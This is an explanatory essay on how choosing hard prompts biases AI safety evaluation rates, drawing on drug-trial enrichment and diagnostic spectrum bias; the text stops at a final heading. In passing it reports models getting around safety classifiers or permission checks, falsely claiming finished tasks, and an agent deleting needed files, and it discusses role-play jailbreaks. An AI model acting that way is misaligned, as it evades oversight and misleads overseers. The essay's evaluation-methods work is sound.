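# How selecting prompts, users and environments for signal biases estimates of AI safety

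## What a safety test samples, and how selection changes the number

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves in ways its developer, a regulator or the public would consider harmful. Usually, an evaluator assembles a set of prompts (the requests or conversations a user might send), runs a language model on each one, and has a person or a second model judge every response against a written policy. The share of responses that break the policy is the failure rate on that set. Companies report these rates in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a new model. Regulators have begun to treat such tests as the main empirical basis for oversight, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026).

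Other evaluations measure the effects of a model's outputs. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of uplift studies, which compare how well people complete a task with and without an AI model. It also notes that all safety tests measure proxies, since testers don't carry out a biological attack to learn whether a chatbot would help with one.

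Even with a perfect proxy, evaluators cannot try every prompt, so the failure rate they measure depends on which prompts they choose as well as on the model. According to Kaur, an observed harm rate is conditional on the model, the way of eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling procedure. An evaluator who changes any of the last four can get a different rate from the same model.

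### Why evaluators go looking for failures

Evaluators seldom draw their prompts at random from ordinary use, partly because many failures of current models are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around a safety classifier or a permission check in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that the company monitored internally. At exactly 0.01%, someone who read 1,000 random completions would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. Each completion also takes computing time to generate and effort to grade, and difficult ones may need an expert, so random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures.

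Tests also become less informative as models improve. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models performed close to perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. The company replaced it with a harder set drawn from production data (real user conversations). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses tests of this kind, built around cases that existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

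To test Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote plainly harmful requests to make the bad intent less explicit, generating 5,000 prompts for each of 14 policy areas. The model still gave a harmless response 99.18% of the time. Every recent model scored above 98%, so an evaluator who wants to tell them apart would naturally look for harder prompts. Medical researchers do something similar, called enrichment, when they choose patients likely to show an effect.

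### Three questions for one test set

People then use a test set built in this way to answer three different questions: whether the failure can happen at all, how often it happens, and which of two models fails less. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe two "intertwined goals" of current tests: stress-testing a model in situations that hardly ever arise, and characterising its misbehaviour, including how often it will occur after release. The stress-testing prompts come from what they call a "deliberately distorted slice" of the possible inputs.

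Distortion from selection matters little when the question is whether a model can do something at all. If a model once gives working instructions for a weapon and an independent tester reproduces the result, the model has that capability, however odd the prompt. In Kaur's account, if a testing procedure raises a false alarm one time in a hundred, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. A clean run barely changes those odds when the failure is rare. For this question, an evaluator should select as aggressively as the budget allows.

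A frequency is meaningful only for a specified set of cases. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3 (2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on the fixed questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its expected score on a wider population of questions. Generalized accuracy covers more questions, but they are still like those on the benchmark, so it describes real use only if those questions represent real use.

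Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons between models are often unreliable too, even though any distortion might seem to affect both models equally. They focus on the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that draw out the unwanted behaviour, and use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. The claim that the new treatment is better is about patients outside the trial, and the trial figures only estimate what would happen to them. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, adding more patients would not have made the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want red-teamers, the people who attack a system to find its faults, to specify a distribution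 of harmful prompts to which their success rates refer.

### The true rate and the covariance identity

A claim about frequency involves two populations. The *target population* is the set of conversations, users or tasks that the safety claim covers, each with its real frequency. The *evaluation population* is the set of prompts, people or environments that the evaluator tests. The *selection rule* is the procedure, written or unwritten, by which cases enter the test.

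If the claim is that attackers seldom get past a model, the target population is attacks rather than ordinary traffic, and a set of hostile prompts might represent it rather well. Kaur compared two widely cited sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but it remains unclear how well they represent attackers because, as far as Kaur knows, nobody has published a large collection of real attacks.

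Models generate their responses partly at random, so a model can pass on one run of a prompt and fail on the next. Let r(x) be the chance that the model fails on case x. Kaur cites a prompt from Anthropic's tests of Claude 2 on which the model failed in about half of the sampled responses, so r(x) for that prompt was around 0.5. The *true rate* is the mean of r(x) over the target population.

Now let p(x) be the share of the target population that case x makes up, and q(x) its share of the evaluation population. Their ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), measures how over-represented the case is in the test. A case with w(x) = 500 turns up there 500 times as often as in reality, and one that the evaluator left out has w(x) = 0. Summing over all cases,

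true rate = Σ p(x) r(x)

test rate = Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) r(x)

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Over the target population the mean of w(x) is Σ p(x) w(x) = Σ q(x), which is 1, so the product of the means is just the true rate. It follows that

**test rate − true rate = Cov(r(x), w(x))**

with the covariance taken over the target population. The derivation needs no assumption about the model or the grader. It does require that every case in the test occur in the target population with some frequency, however small. A prompt that no user would ever send has p(x) = 0, and its failures have no counterpart in the true rate at all.

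Selection leaves the expected rate unchanged only when this covariance is zero. The covariance is zero when the sample has the right proportions, because w(x) is then 1 everywhere. It is also zero when the selection rule is unrelated to failure, such as taking conversations whose random identifier ends in 7. A rule designed to pick likely failures makes the covariance positive if it works, and the test then overstates the true rate.

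A hard test can also underestimate the failure rate. Evaluators choose prompts by guessing where a model will fail. If a new model fails instead in conversations that nobody thought worth testing, then r(x) is high where w(x) is low. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which failures are confined to a region that makes up nearly all of real use but that the test almost never samples. The test can then find no failures even though the model fails almost everywhere, so a clean result sets no upper limit on the true rate unless the evaluator can justify some link between the test population and real use.

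### An invented example

Suppose that 98.9% of a chatbot's conversations are ordinary, 1% are borderline and 0.1% are hostile. Model A fails in 0.01% of the ordinary conversations, 1% of the borderline ones and 20% of the hostile ones. An evaluator looking for failures builds a test set that is 10% ordinary, 40% borderline and 50% hostile. The developer later trains model B, which fails half as often as A in hostile conversations but five times as often in ordinary ones.

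| | Ordinary | Borderline | Hostile | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Share of test set | 10% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Over-representation, w | 0.10 | 40 | 500 | mean 1 over traffic |
| **Model A:** failure rate | 0.01% | 1% | 20% | |
| failures per 100,000 real conversations | 9.89 | 10 | 20 | 39.89 |
| failures per 100,000 test prompts | 1 | 400 | 10,000 | 10,401 |
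| **Model B:** failure rate | 0.05% | 1% | 10% | |
| failures per 100,000 real conversations | 49.45 | 10 | 10 | 69.45 |
| failures per 100,000 test prompts | 5 | 400 | 5,000 | 5,405 |

Model A's true failure rate is about 0.04%. Its test rate is 10.4%, about 260 times higher, and the difference is the covariance. Selection makes failures easier for the evaluator to find, because model A fails about once in ten test prompts, compared with about once in 2,500 conversations in random traffic. But ordinary conversations produce a quarter of the model's real failures and only one in ten thousand of its test failures.

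That neglect hides the problem with model B, whose true failure rate has risen to about 69 per 100,000 conversations. Its test rate has fallen by almost half, to 5.4%, and a developer might well announce that as a large gain in safety. Per 100,000 conversations, model B fails 10 fewer times on hostile prompts but nearly 40 more times on ordinary ones. An increase in the ordinary failure rate from 0.01% to just over 0.02% would have been enough to cancel the gain, and this test set would not have detected it.

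Giving a hostile user help with an attack can reasonably count as a worse failure than a stray lapse in ordinary conversation. In the example, model B is safer if a hostile failure does more than about four times the harm of an ordinary one, but the developer then has to argue for that ratio openly. The test set also contains a weighting, in which a hostile conversation counts about 5,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and nobody chose it as a judgement about harm. Explicit judgements of severity are uncommon. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of cases passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

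### More data, and the same error

The usual margins of error cover random error, the chance variation between one sample and the next, but not selection bias. With 1,000 prompts, model A's test rate would have a 95% margin of about 1.9 percentage points either way. With 100,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, but the interval would narrow around 10.4%, which is not the model's rate in real traffic. A single conversation drawn at random from traffic would estimate that rate with a lower average squared error than any number of these test prompts.

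Survey statisticians know this problem well. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the same identity for a large non-random sample: the error of its mean equals the covariance between being in the sample and the outcome, divided by the fraction of the population sampled. Even a small covariance can therefore make a large survey inaccurate. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the example of the 2016 US presidential election, where the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded was only about −0.005. As a result, 2.3 million survey responses estimated his share of the vote no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 people who all answered truthfully. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's description of this effect, which he calls the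 Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Large synthetic test sets can lead to similar overconfidence. In Anthropic's harder test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses 99.28% of the time and Opus 4.6 99.18%, each with a margin of 0.04 percentage points. Anthropic said the difference was statistically significant largely because of the number of samples, and it found no meaningful difference when it read the responses. The margins describe how precisely it measured the two models on prompts of that kind, not how often users send such prompts.

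### A wrong level and a wrong ranking

A test can misestimate models' failure rates and still rank the models correctly. If model B failed no more often than model A on any kind of case, and less often on some kind that both populations contain, B would have the lower failure rate in both populations, whatever their mix of cases. The ranking can reverse only if each model does better than the other on some kinds of case. Replacing r(x) with the difference between the two models' failure chances in the same algebra shows that the error in the comparison is the covariance of that difference with w(x).

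Successive models do improve on some behaviors while getting worse on others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Because of such changes, evaluators can't work out once how far a test overstates the true rate and divide every later result by that factor. A factor calculated from model A would give an estimate of about 21 failures per 100,000 for model B, less than a third of the real figure.

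Rankings of harms can go wrong in the same way. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with the frequency of each type of request in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The model failed to refuse 19.4% of benchmark prompts about violence and extremism and 15.2% of those about sexual content, but requests about violence made up only 0.79% of the real conversations, compared with 5.93% for sexual content. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives roughly 150 failures per 100,000 queries for violence and 900 for sexual content, which reverses the ranking. (The paper prints other products for these two categories, but they do not follow from its own inputs.) The calculation assumes that benchmark prompts are as hard as real requests in the same category. That is doubtful, but the gap in difficulty would have to vary greatly between the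 two categories to cancel a sixfold difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of measurement for two real models. On deliberately difficult prompts about sexual content, the share of acceptable responses rose from 94.4% for GPT-5.5 to 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a roughly representative sample of past conversations, the forecast rate of violations also rose, by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. Both changes are uncertain, because the first is tiny and the second passed a lenient significance test that did not correct for the number of categories compared. These results don't prove that safety improved on one measure and worsened on the other, but a developer with only the difficult prompts would have had no reason to look for a rise in violations. The difference in level between the two measures is much less uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5.2% of the difficult prompts,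 over 70 times its forecast rate in ordinary use.

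## Enriched drug trials and what carries over to safety tests

*Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance for drug companies, defines enrichment as the planned use of any patient characteristic to select a study population in which a drug's effect is easier to detect than in an unselected one. Temple, a senior FDA official, says in a 2013 set of slides, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials*, that almost every trial does this to some degree.

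Investigators usually select the patients first and then randomly assign them to the drug or a comparison treatment. The two groups therefore differ only by chance before treatment, so the difference in their outcomes is a fair estimate of the drug's effect in patients of that kind. The FDA accepts that enrichment does not generally undermine conclusions about those patients. Its main concern is whether the conclusions apply to anyone else. Similarly, an evaluator who runs two AI models on the same hard prompts gets a fair comparison on those prompts, but the result may not hold for other prompts.

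The FDA describes three strategies for enriching trials: reducing variability, choosing patients at high risk, and choosing patients likely to respond to the treatment. Its guidance concerns medical products, so the parallels with AI evaluation are only analogies.

### Reducing variability

To reduce variability, investigators look for patients who definitely have the disease, have steady readings before treatment and are likely to take their medicine. They exclude people who improve on a placebo, who may drop out, or whose other illnesses could stop them from finishing. Because the results then vary less by chance, a smaller trial can detect the same effect.

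*Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) describes a depression trial in which the investigators first gave 132 patients a placebo for a week and excluded 19 who improved. Among the patients they then randomised, 75% responded to an antidepressant plus a second drug, pindolol, compared with 59% for the antidepressant plus a placebo. If the 19 had stayed and responded equally in both groups, the rates would have been 78% and 65%. The exclusions raised the apparent benefit from 13 percentage points to 16, enough to make it statistically significant.

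The comparison remains valid for patients like those in the trial. But the FDA warns that some exclusions leave doctors with too little information about elderly patients and people with several illnesses, who will also receive the drug. It also doubts that other illnesses always interfere with measuring a drug's effect. When they don't, excluding patients who have them does not improve the measurement.

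AI evaluators do something similar when they drop noisy tasks. Some tasks are noisy because the instructions are ambiguous or the grader is unreliable, and removing them is like checking that the patients have the disease. Other tasks look noisy because the model passes on one run and fails on the next. That inconsistency is part of the model's behaviour, so removing those tasks changes what the test measures. Suppose a model never fails on 90 of 100 equally common prompts and fails half the time on the other 10. Its failure rate is 5%, but an evaluator who keeps only the prompts with consistent results will report zero. The same rule could raise the reported rate if the model always failed on many of the consistent prompts.

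### Choosing high-risk cases

*Prognostic enrichment* means selecting patients with a high chance of the outcome that the trial counts, such as a death or a heart attack. The FDA gives the example of a drug that halves mortality, from 10% to 5% in a high-risk group and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk group. The number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

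where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the drug. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the high-risk group this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 patients per arm. For the low-risk group it gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700.

| | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients |
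|---|---|---|
| Deaths without and with the drug | 10% and 5% | 1% and 0.5% |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute reduction | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Patients needed per arm | about 430 | about 4,700 |
| Expected deaths in the whole trial | about 65 | about 70 |
| Patients treated to prevent one death | 20 | 200 |

Both trials need roughly the same number of deaths to reach a conclusion, but the high-risk trial needs far fewer patients to observe them. For example, CONSENSUS, the first major trial of the heart-failure drug enalapril, recruited only very ill patients, and 44% of those on placebo died within six months. As a result, 253 patients were enough to show that the drug reduced deaths by 40%. Later trials in less ill patients needed between 2,000 and 4,000 people and had to count other events alongside deaths.

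AI evaluators can similarly enrich a test by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures. By the same formula, an evaluator would need about 430 prompts per model to detect that a 10% failure rate had halved. If the rate were 0.05%, roughly what OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.5's violations on sexual content in ordinary use, the evaluator would need about 94,000 conversations per model.

The absolute reduction doesn't carry over to lower-risk groups. A drug could save 5 in 100 high-risk patients but only 5 in 1,000 low-risk ones, and a safety measure that prevents 5 failures per 100 hard prompts will prevent far fewer per 100 ordinary conversations. The relative reduction carries over only if it is the same at every level of risk. The FDA generally expects this in trials that use prognostic enrichment, but in the enalapril trials the sicker patients had a larger relative benefit as well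 as a larger absolute one.

No general law makes relative effects constant. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) describes both that assumption and its main rival, a constant odds ratio, as purely empirical. (The odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event.) The choice matters when failure rates on a hard test are high. Suppose a new model reduces failures on hard prompts from 60% to 40%, and the old model fails in 1% of ordinary conversations. A constant relative risk implies that the new model will fail in 0.67% of them, but a constant odds ratio implies 0.45%. The hard test alone can't show which assumption, if either, is right.

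Relative effects can also change direction. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* warns that the net relative benefit may vary with risk if a treatment does even a little harm. Suppose a drug halves deaths from a disease but itself kills 0.4% of the people who take it. It reduces mortality from 10% to 5.4% in one group and from 1% to 0.9% in another, but raises it from 0.5% to 0.65% in a third. Safety training that prevents failures on hostile prompts but introduces a small new error everywhere would have the same pattern, as with model B in the earlier invented example. OpenAI has begun to test whether relative changes hold across real prompts, by comparing its hard prompts with a representative sample of conversations.

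High-risk patients are also useful in trials meant to rule out harm. The FDA recommends including them when a company tests a new diabetes drug for damage to the heart, since a trial with few heart attacks could not rule out an increase. If investigators select high-risk patients badly, a trial meant to show that a drug is better than another only becomes less efficient, but one meant to show that it is no worse can reach a false conclusion. Similarly, a developer learns little if a new model is no worse than its predecessor on prompts that both now pass.

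### Choosing cases where the treatment should work

*Predictive enrichment* means selecting the patients who are most likely to benefit from a treatment. The breast-cancer drug trastuzumab targets a receptor called HER2. About a quarter of breast cancers produce too much of it, and the drug's main trials in advanced disease enrolled only patients with these tumours. Median survival rose by about five months. The FDA estimates that the gain would have been less than two months among all patients with advanced breast cancer.

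A marker, such as excess HER2, divides patients into positive and negative groups. If a quarter of patients are positive and the drug does nothing for the rest, the average effect in an unselected trial is a quarter of the effect in positive patients. Because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, the unselected trial needs 16 times as many patients as a trial that enrolls only positive patients. If negative patients get half the benefit, the average effect is 62.5% of the full one, and the unselected trial needs only about 2.6 times as many.

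A successful trial of this kind shows that the drug works in marker-positive patients. It overstates both the relative and the absolute benefit for an unselected population, because patients were selected for their responsiveness to the drug.

A developer does the same thing by testing a safeguard only on the attacks it was built to stop. Suppose a filter trained on role-play jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as fiction, stops 80% of them and no other attacks. If role-play makes up a quarter of all attacks, the filter stops 20% overall. That figure may fall after release, because attackers can switch techniques once they learn that role-play is usually blocked. Patients can't change their tumour's receptors to avoid a drug. If role-play fell to 5% of attacks, the same filter would stop only 4% overall.

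A bad result is especially informative when it comes from a population chosen to favour the treatment. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 70% on the drugs, and the drugs still more than doubled mortality. Patients who had failed to respond could not explain that result. Similarly, if a safeguard fails on the attacks its developers had in mind, they don't need a wider sample to know that it has a problem.

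### Run-in periods

Some trials select patients through a run-in period, in which everyone eligible takes the drug or a placebo. The investigators then randomise only those who took it reliably, tolerated it or responded to it. Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues found run-ins in 48 of 262 reports published in four leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016 (*Prerandomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases*).

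The Physicians' Health Study tested whether aspirin prevents heart attacks in male doctors. During an 18-week run-in the candidates took aspirin, along with a placebo for the study's other treatment, and the investigators then left out the third who had not followed the regimen. Among the rest, aspirin reduced the risk of a heart attack to 0.56 times the risk on placebo. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues recalculated the figure on the assumption that the excluded men would have gained nothing from aspirin:

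0.56 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.33 ≈ 0.71

The reduction in risk falls from 44% to 29%. Doctors would have trouble applying the 44% figure only to patients who take their pills, because they are poor at predicting which patients will.

Run-ins may not distort results this much on average. Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, examined 66 cardiovascular prevention trials with run-ins and 111 without. Treatment reduced cardiovascular events by 17% in the trials with run-ins and by 12% in the others, a difference in the expected direction that could have been due to chance. They also found no clear difference in how often side effects led patients to stop treatment.

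Their review did not cover treatment of heart failure, where a run-in can hide serious harms. Before a large US trial of carvedilol, investigators gave the drug to 1,197 eligible patients and excluded 67 because of adverse events, including 7 who died. In the randomised phase, 5.7% of patients on carvedilol stopped treatment because of adverse reactions, compared with 7.8% on placebo, so the drug appeared to be better tolerated. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues calculated that if carvedilol had caused all 60 of the non-fatal events in the run-in, its rate of adverse effects would have been 1.8 times the placebo rate. That is an upper estimate, since some of these patients would have deteriorated anyway and the run-in had no control group. The evidence that carvedilol reduces mortality is firmer, because the reduction remained when all 7 deaths were counted against the drug.

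AI evaluators could hide harms in a similar way by discarding test runs that crash. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes files its test environment needs to run. If the evaluator treats every crash as a technical fault and repeats the run, the results will leave out the cases in which the agent did this damage. Similar screening can remove participants from studies of people using AI. In both cases, evaluators should report how many runs or participants they excluded and why.

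### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

Spironolactone, another heart-failure drug, shows what can happen when doctors use a treatment outside the patients and conditions of its trial. In the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), the drug reduced deaths among patients with severe heart failure by 30%. According to Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of the drug's label, the investigators excluded anyone whose blood potassium was high or whose creatinine level indicated poor kidney function. They tested the remaining patients' blood every four weeks for the first twelve weeks. These precautions matter because spironolactone can cause hyperkalaemia, a high level of blood potassium that can stop the heart. A review, *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, reports severe hyperkalaemia in only 2% of the RALES patients on spironolactone and 1% of those on placebo.

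Doctors prescribed spironolactone much more widely once the trial results were out. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, followed prescriptions and hospital records for people aged 66 and over in Ontario. Among recent heart-failure patients taking ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug, hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11.0 per 1,000 in 2001. The researchers estimated that this meant 560 extra admissions and 73 extra hospital deaths in 2001 alone. Deaths from all causes did not fall significantly. The US had approved spironolactone in 1960, as the University of Dundee notes, so the harm followed a new use of an already approved drug.

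*Spironolactone Therapy for Patients with Heart Failure* (Giordano, 2006) reports that in the United States, prescribing of the drug for heart failure increased more than sevenfold, and that doctors also gave it to patients who did not meet the RALES criteria. The Ontario figures don't show how many of the extra deaths occurred in such patients. Selection plausibly explains some of them, though, because poor kidney function is a known risk factor for hyperkalaemia and the trial had excluded patients with the worst kidney function.

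Monitoring probably mattered too. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) found a similar surge in prescriptions in the Tayside region of Scotland, but no increase in admissions for hyperkalaemia. Blood tests roughly doubled as prescriptions rose, and the researchers credit this monitoring for the difference, although an observational study can't prove it. RALES therefore differed from ordinary practice in its safeguards as well as its patients. A developer would repeat both differences by testing a model on screened prompts behind an output filter, then selling it for general use to customers who run it without the filter.

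### Studying the cases outside the selection

The FDA's remedy for predictive enrichment is to include some marker-negative patients in most of the trials that support a drug's approval. It makes an exception when earlier studies or a well-understood mechanism show that these patients will not respond, and it may require less evidence about them if the drug is very toxic. The problem is less serious with prognostic enrichment. The FDA has generally approved drugs based on trials in high-risk patients alone, and companies have often studied lower-risk patients later.

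In the design that the FDA describes, investigators first determine every patient's marker status, then randomise within the marker-positive and marker-negative groups. They make the marker-positive group large enough to give a firm answer and choose the size of the marker-negative group separately. The marker-negative group is usually too small to show whether the drug has a modest effect, but it provides some estimate where there would otherwise be none. The FDA considers that estimate more important when the marker's cutoff is uncertain, when doctors will be tempted to prescribe the drug to everyone, or when marker-negative patients are a large majority.

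For a safeguard, the closest equivalent is a separate sample of attacks that it was not designed to stop. If the filter in the role-play example blocked 20% of 200 other attacks, the 95% margin would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. That is too wide to detect a small improvement, but narrow enough to show that the 80% success rate does not carry over to these attacks. The evaluator also needs ordinary conversations, because a safeguard can interrupt harmless users who do not need its protection. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations are hostile, a filter that stops 80 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will interrupt about 100 harmless ones.

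The FDA also wants companies to report how they selected patients and how many failed the entry test, and to describe the selection on the drug's label. An AI developer could similarly state in a system card how many candidate prompts it discarded and under what rule.

### When attackers choose the prompts

Security testers have a good reason to resist the comparison with drug trials, because attackers search for prompts that defeat a model, while patients do not look for circumstances in which a drug will fail. Attackers can reword a request, try it again, or copy a prompt that worked for someone else. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. On this view, hard cases are the right population to test, and averaging them with ordinary traffic would hide the failures that matter most.

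This is a good reason to search hard when the claim is that an attack exists, because one reproduced success can prove it. The FDA similarly reasons that an effect in a selected population shows that a drug works, but that doctors still need to know how the effect differs between populations to use the drug well.

A worst-case claim is about the highest chance of failure on any prompt an attacker could find. A test set contains only some of those prompts, so even with the most aggressive selection, the highest failure chance within it is only a lower bound and may be well below the true worst case. The average over a hard set is even less useful. In the earlier invented example, model A's test rate was 10.4%, although it failed on 20% of the hostile prompts. For a worst-case claim, an evaluator should report the most successful attack and the effort it took to find.

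Repeated attempts also change comparisons between models. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time against one model and 10% against another. An attacker who makes 30 independent attempts has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 96% chance against the second. Halving the success rate per attempt would give almost no protection against someone that persistent, though it would still help against people who try only once.

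A claim about how often attacks succeed in practice therefore depends on what real attackers do, including how many times they try. Attackers choose their prompts, but not necessarily the same ones as the evaluator. Many may copy old jailbreaks that no longer work, while a few may be more skilled than any tester. Hard prompts could overstate the success rate of the first group and understate that of the second. Many failures also happen without an attacker searching for the worst prompt, such as when a chatbot gives a parent bad medical advice or an agent deletes the wrong files. The number of people harmed in these cases depends on how often the model fails in ordinary use.

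## Spectrum bias in the classifiers and graders that detect harm

A failure rate depends on both the prompts and the tool that counts the failures. People can't read every conversation, so companies rely on harm classifiers, which flag harmful text, and AI graders, which judge a model's responses. The choice of examples used to check these tools can distort how accurate they appear.

The standard measures that medical researchers use for diagnostic tests also suit classifiers. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

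A classifier's sensitivity depends only on the harmful cases it is given, and its specificity only on the harmless ones. Both change with the kinds of cases in each group, so values measured in one setting may not hold in another.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) credits Ransohoff and Feinstein with first reporting the problem in 1978. They observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, for example with the severity of the disease.

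In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that researchers hoped would reveal bowel cancer. Levels were high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer and much lower in healthy people. The test was much less accurate in later studies, which included patients with earlier-stage cancers and patients with other digestive disorders, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

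A case-control study recruits people who have a disease separately from people who don't. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls "the healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. A cohort study avoids this by recruiting people who share a characteristic, such as a symptom, before finding out who has the disease.

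Pavlou and colleagues cite two attempts to measure the inflation. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs gave an odds ratio 3.0 times as high as cohort designs did, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. A threefold increase would raise a test's apparent sensitivity and specificity from 92% to only about 95%, but it would hide three of every eight errors.

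Rutjes and colleagues later examined 31 meta-analyses and estimated a ratio of 4.9, but only five of their studies compared severe cases with healthy controls. The interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result adds little to the earlier one. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* reports consistent evidence that case-control designs affect accuracy. The biases it covers generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

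Not every test shows the pattern. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* covers 308 studies of tests for blood clots. Studies with doubtful patient selection had an odds ratio 0.74 times that of the others (interval 0.36 to 1.51), which is compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of a rapid DNA test and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of almost 100%. Without the four studies that had used separate control groups, sensitivity was 80% and specificity was 99%, so the expected fall in sensitivity did not appear. There could still be a sizeable bias, because the interval around the 80% ran from 59% to 92%. The test also gave so few false alarms on anyone that easy controls could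 hardly have improved its specificity.

The reference standard used to judge the test mattered far more. Ye and colleagues found a specificity of only 62% in studies that compared the test with bacterial culture alone. They attribute this to cultures that missed real infections, so that correct positive results were counted as false alarms. A harm classifier's measured specificity can be too low for the same reason if it flags subtle harms that the human labellers overlooked.

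### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

A *spectrum effect* is a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity with the mix of cases. *Spectrum bias* is the error of claiming that accuracy measured on one mix applies to another. Elie and Coste speak of bias only when the test's likelihood ratios also differ between groups, because a doctor who uses the wrong group's figures will then get the wrong probability of disease. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result, and a second ratio does the same for negative results.

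Their data come from 1,781 women who had both a cervical smear and the reference examination, an inspection of the cervix with a biopsy of anything abnormal. Some women were attending routine screening, and doctors had referred the others to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear.

| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
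| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |

In screening, 70 women had the disease and 1,250 did not, so the odds of disease were 0.056. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 12.3 gives a probability of about 41% after a positive smear. Using the referral clinic's ratio instead would give about 12%. Age, by contrast, produced a spectrum effect without a bias in the routine readings. After adjustment for other factors, it was related to sensitivity and specificity but not to the likelihood ratios.

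The smear was much less specific in the clinic because all the women without disease there had already had an abnormal result, unlike typical healthy women. Pathologists' expectations probably contributed too. When two pathologists reread the slides without the patient's history and settled any disagreement, specificity in the clinic rose from 60% to 77%. An AI grader that can see a prompt's label, such as "cyberattack", might similarly be more likely to judge the response harmful.

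### Blatant and ambiguous harm

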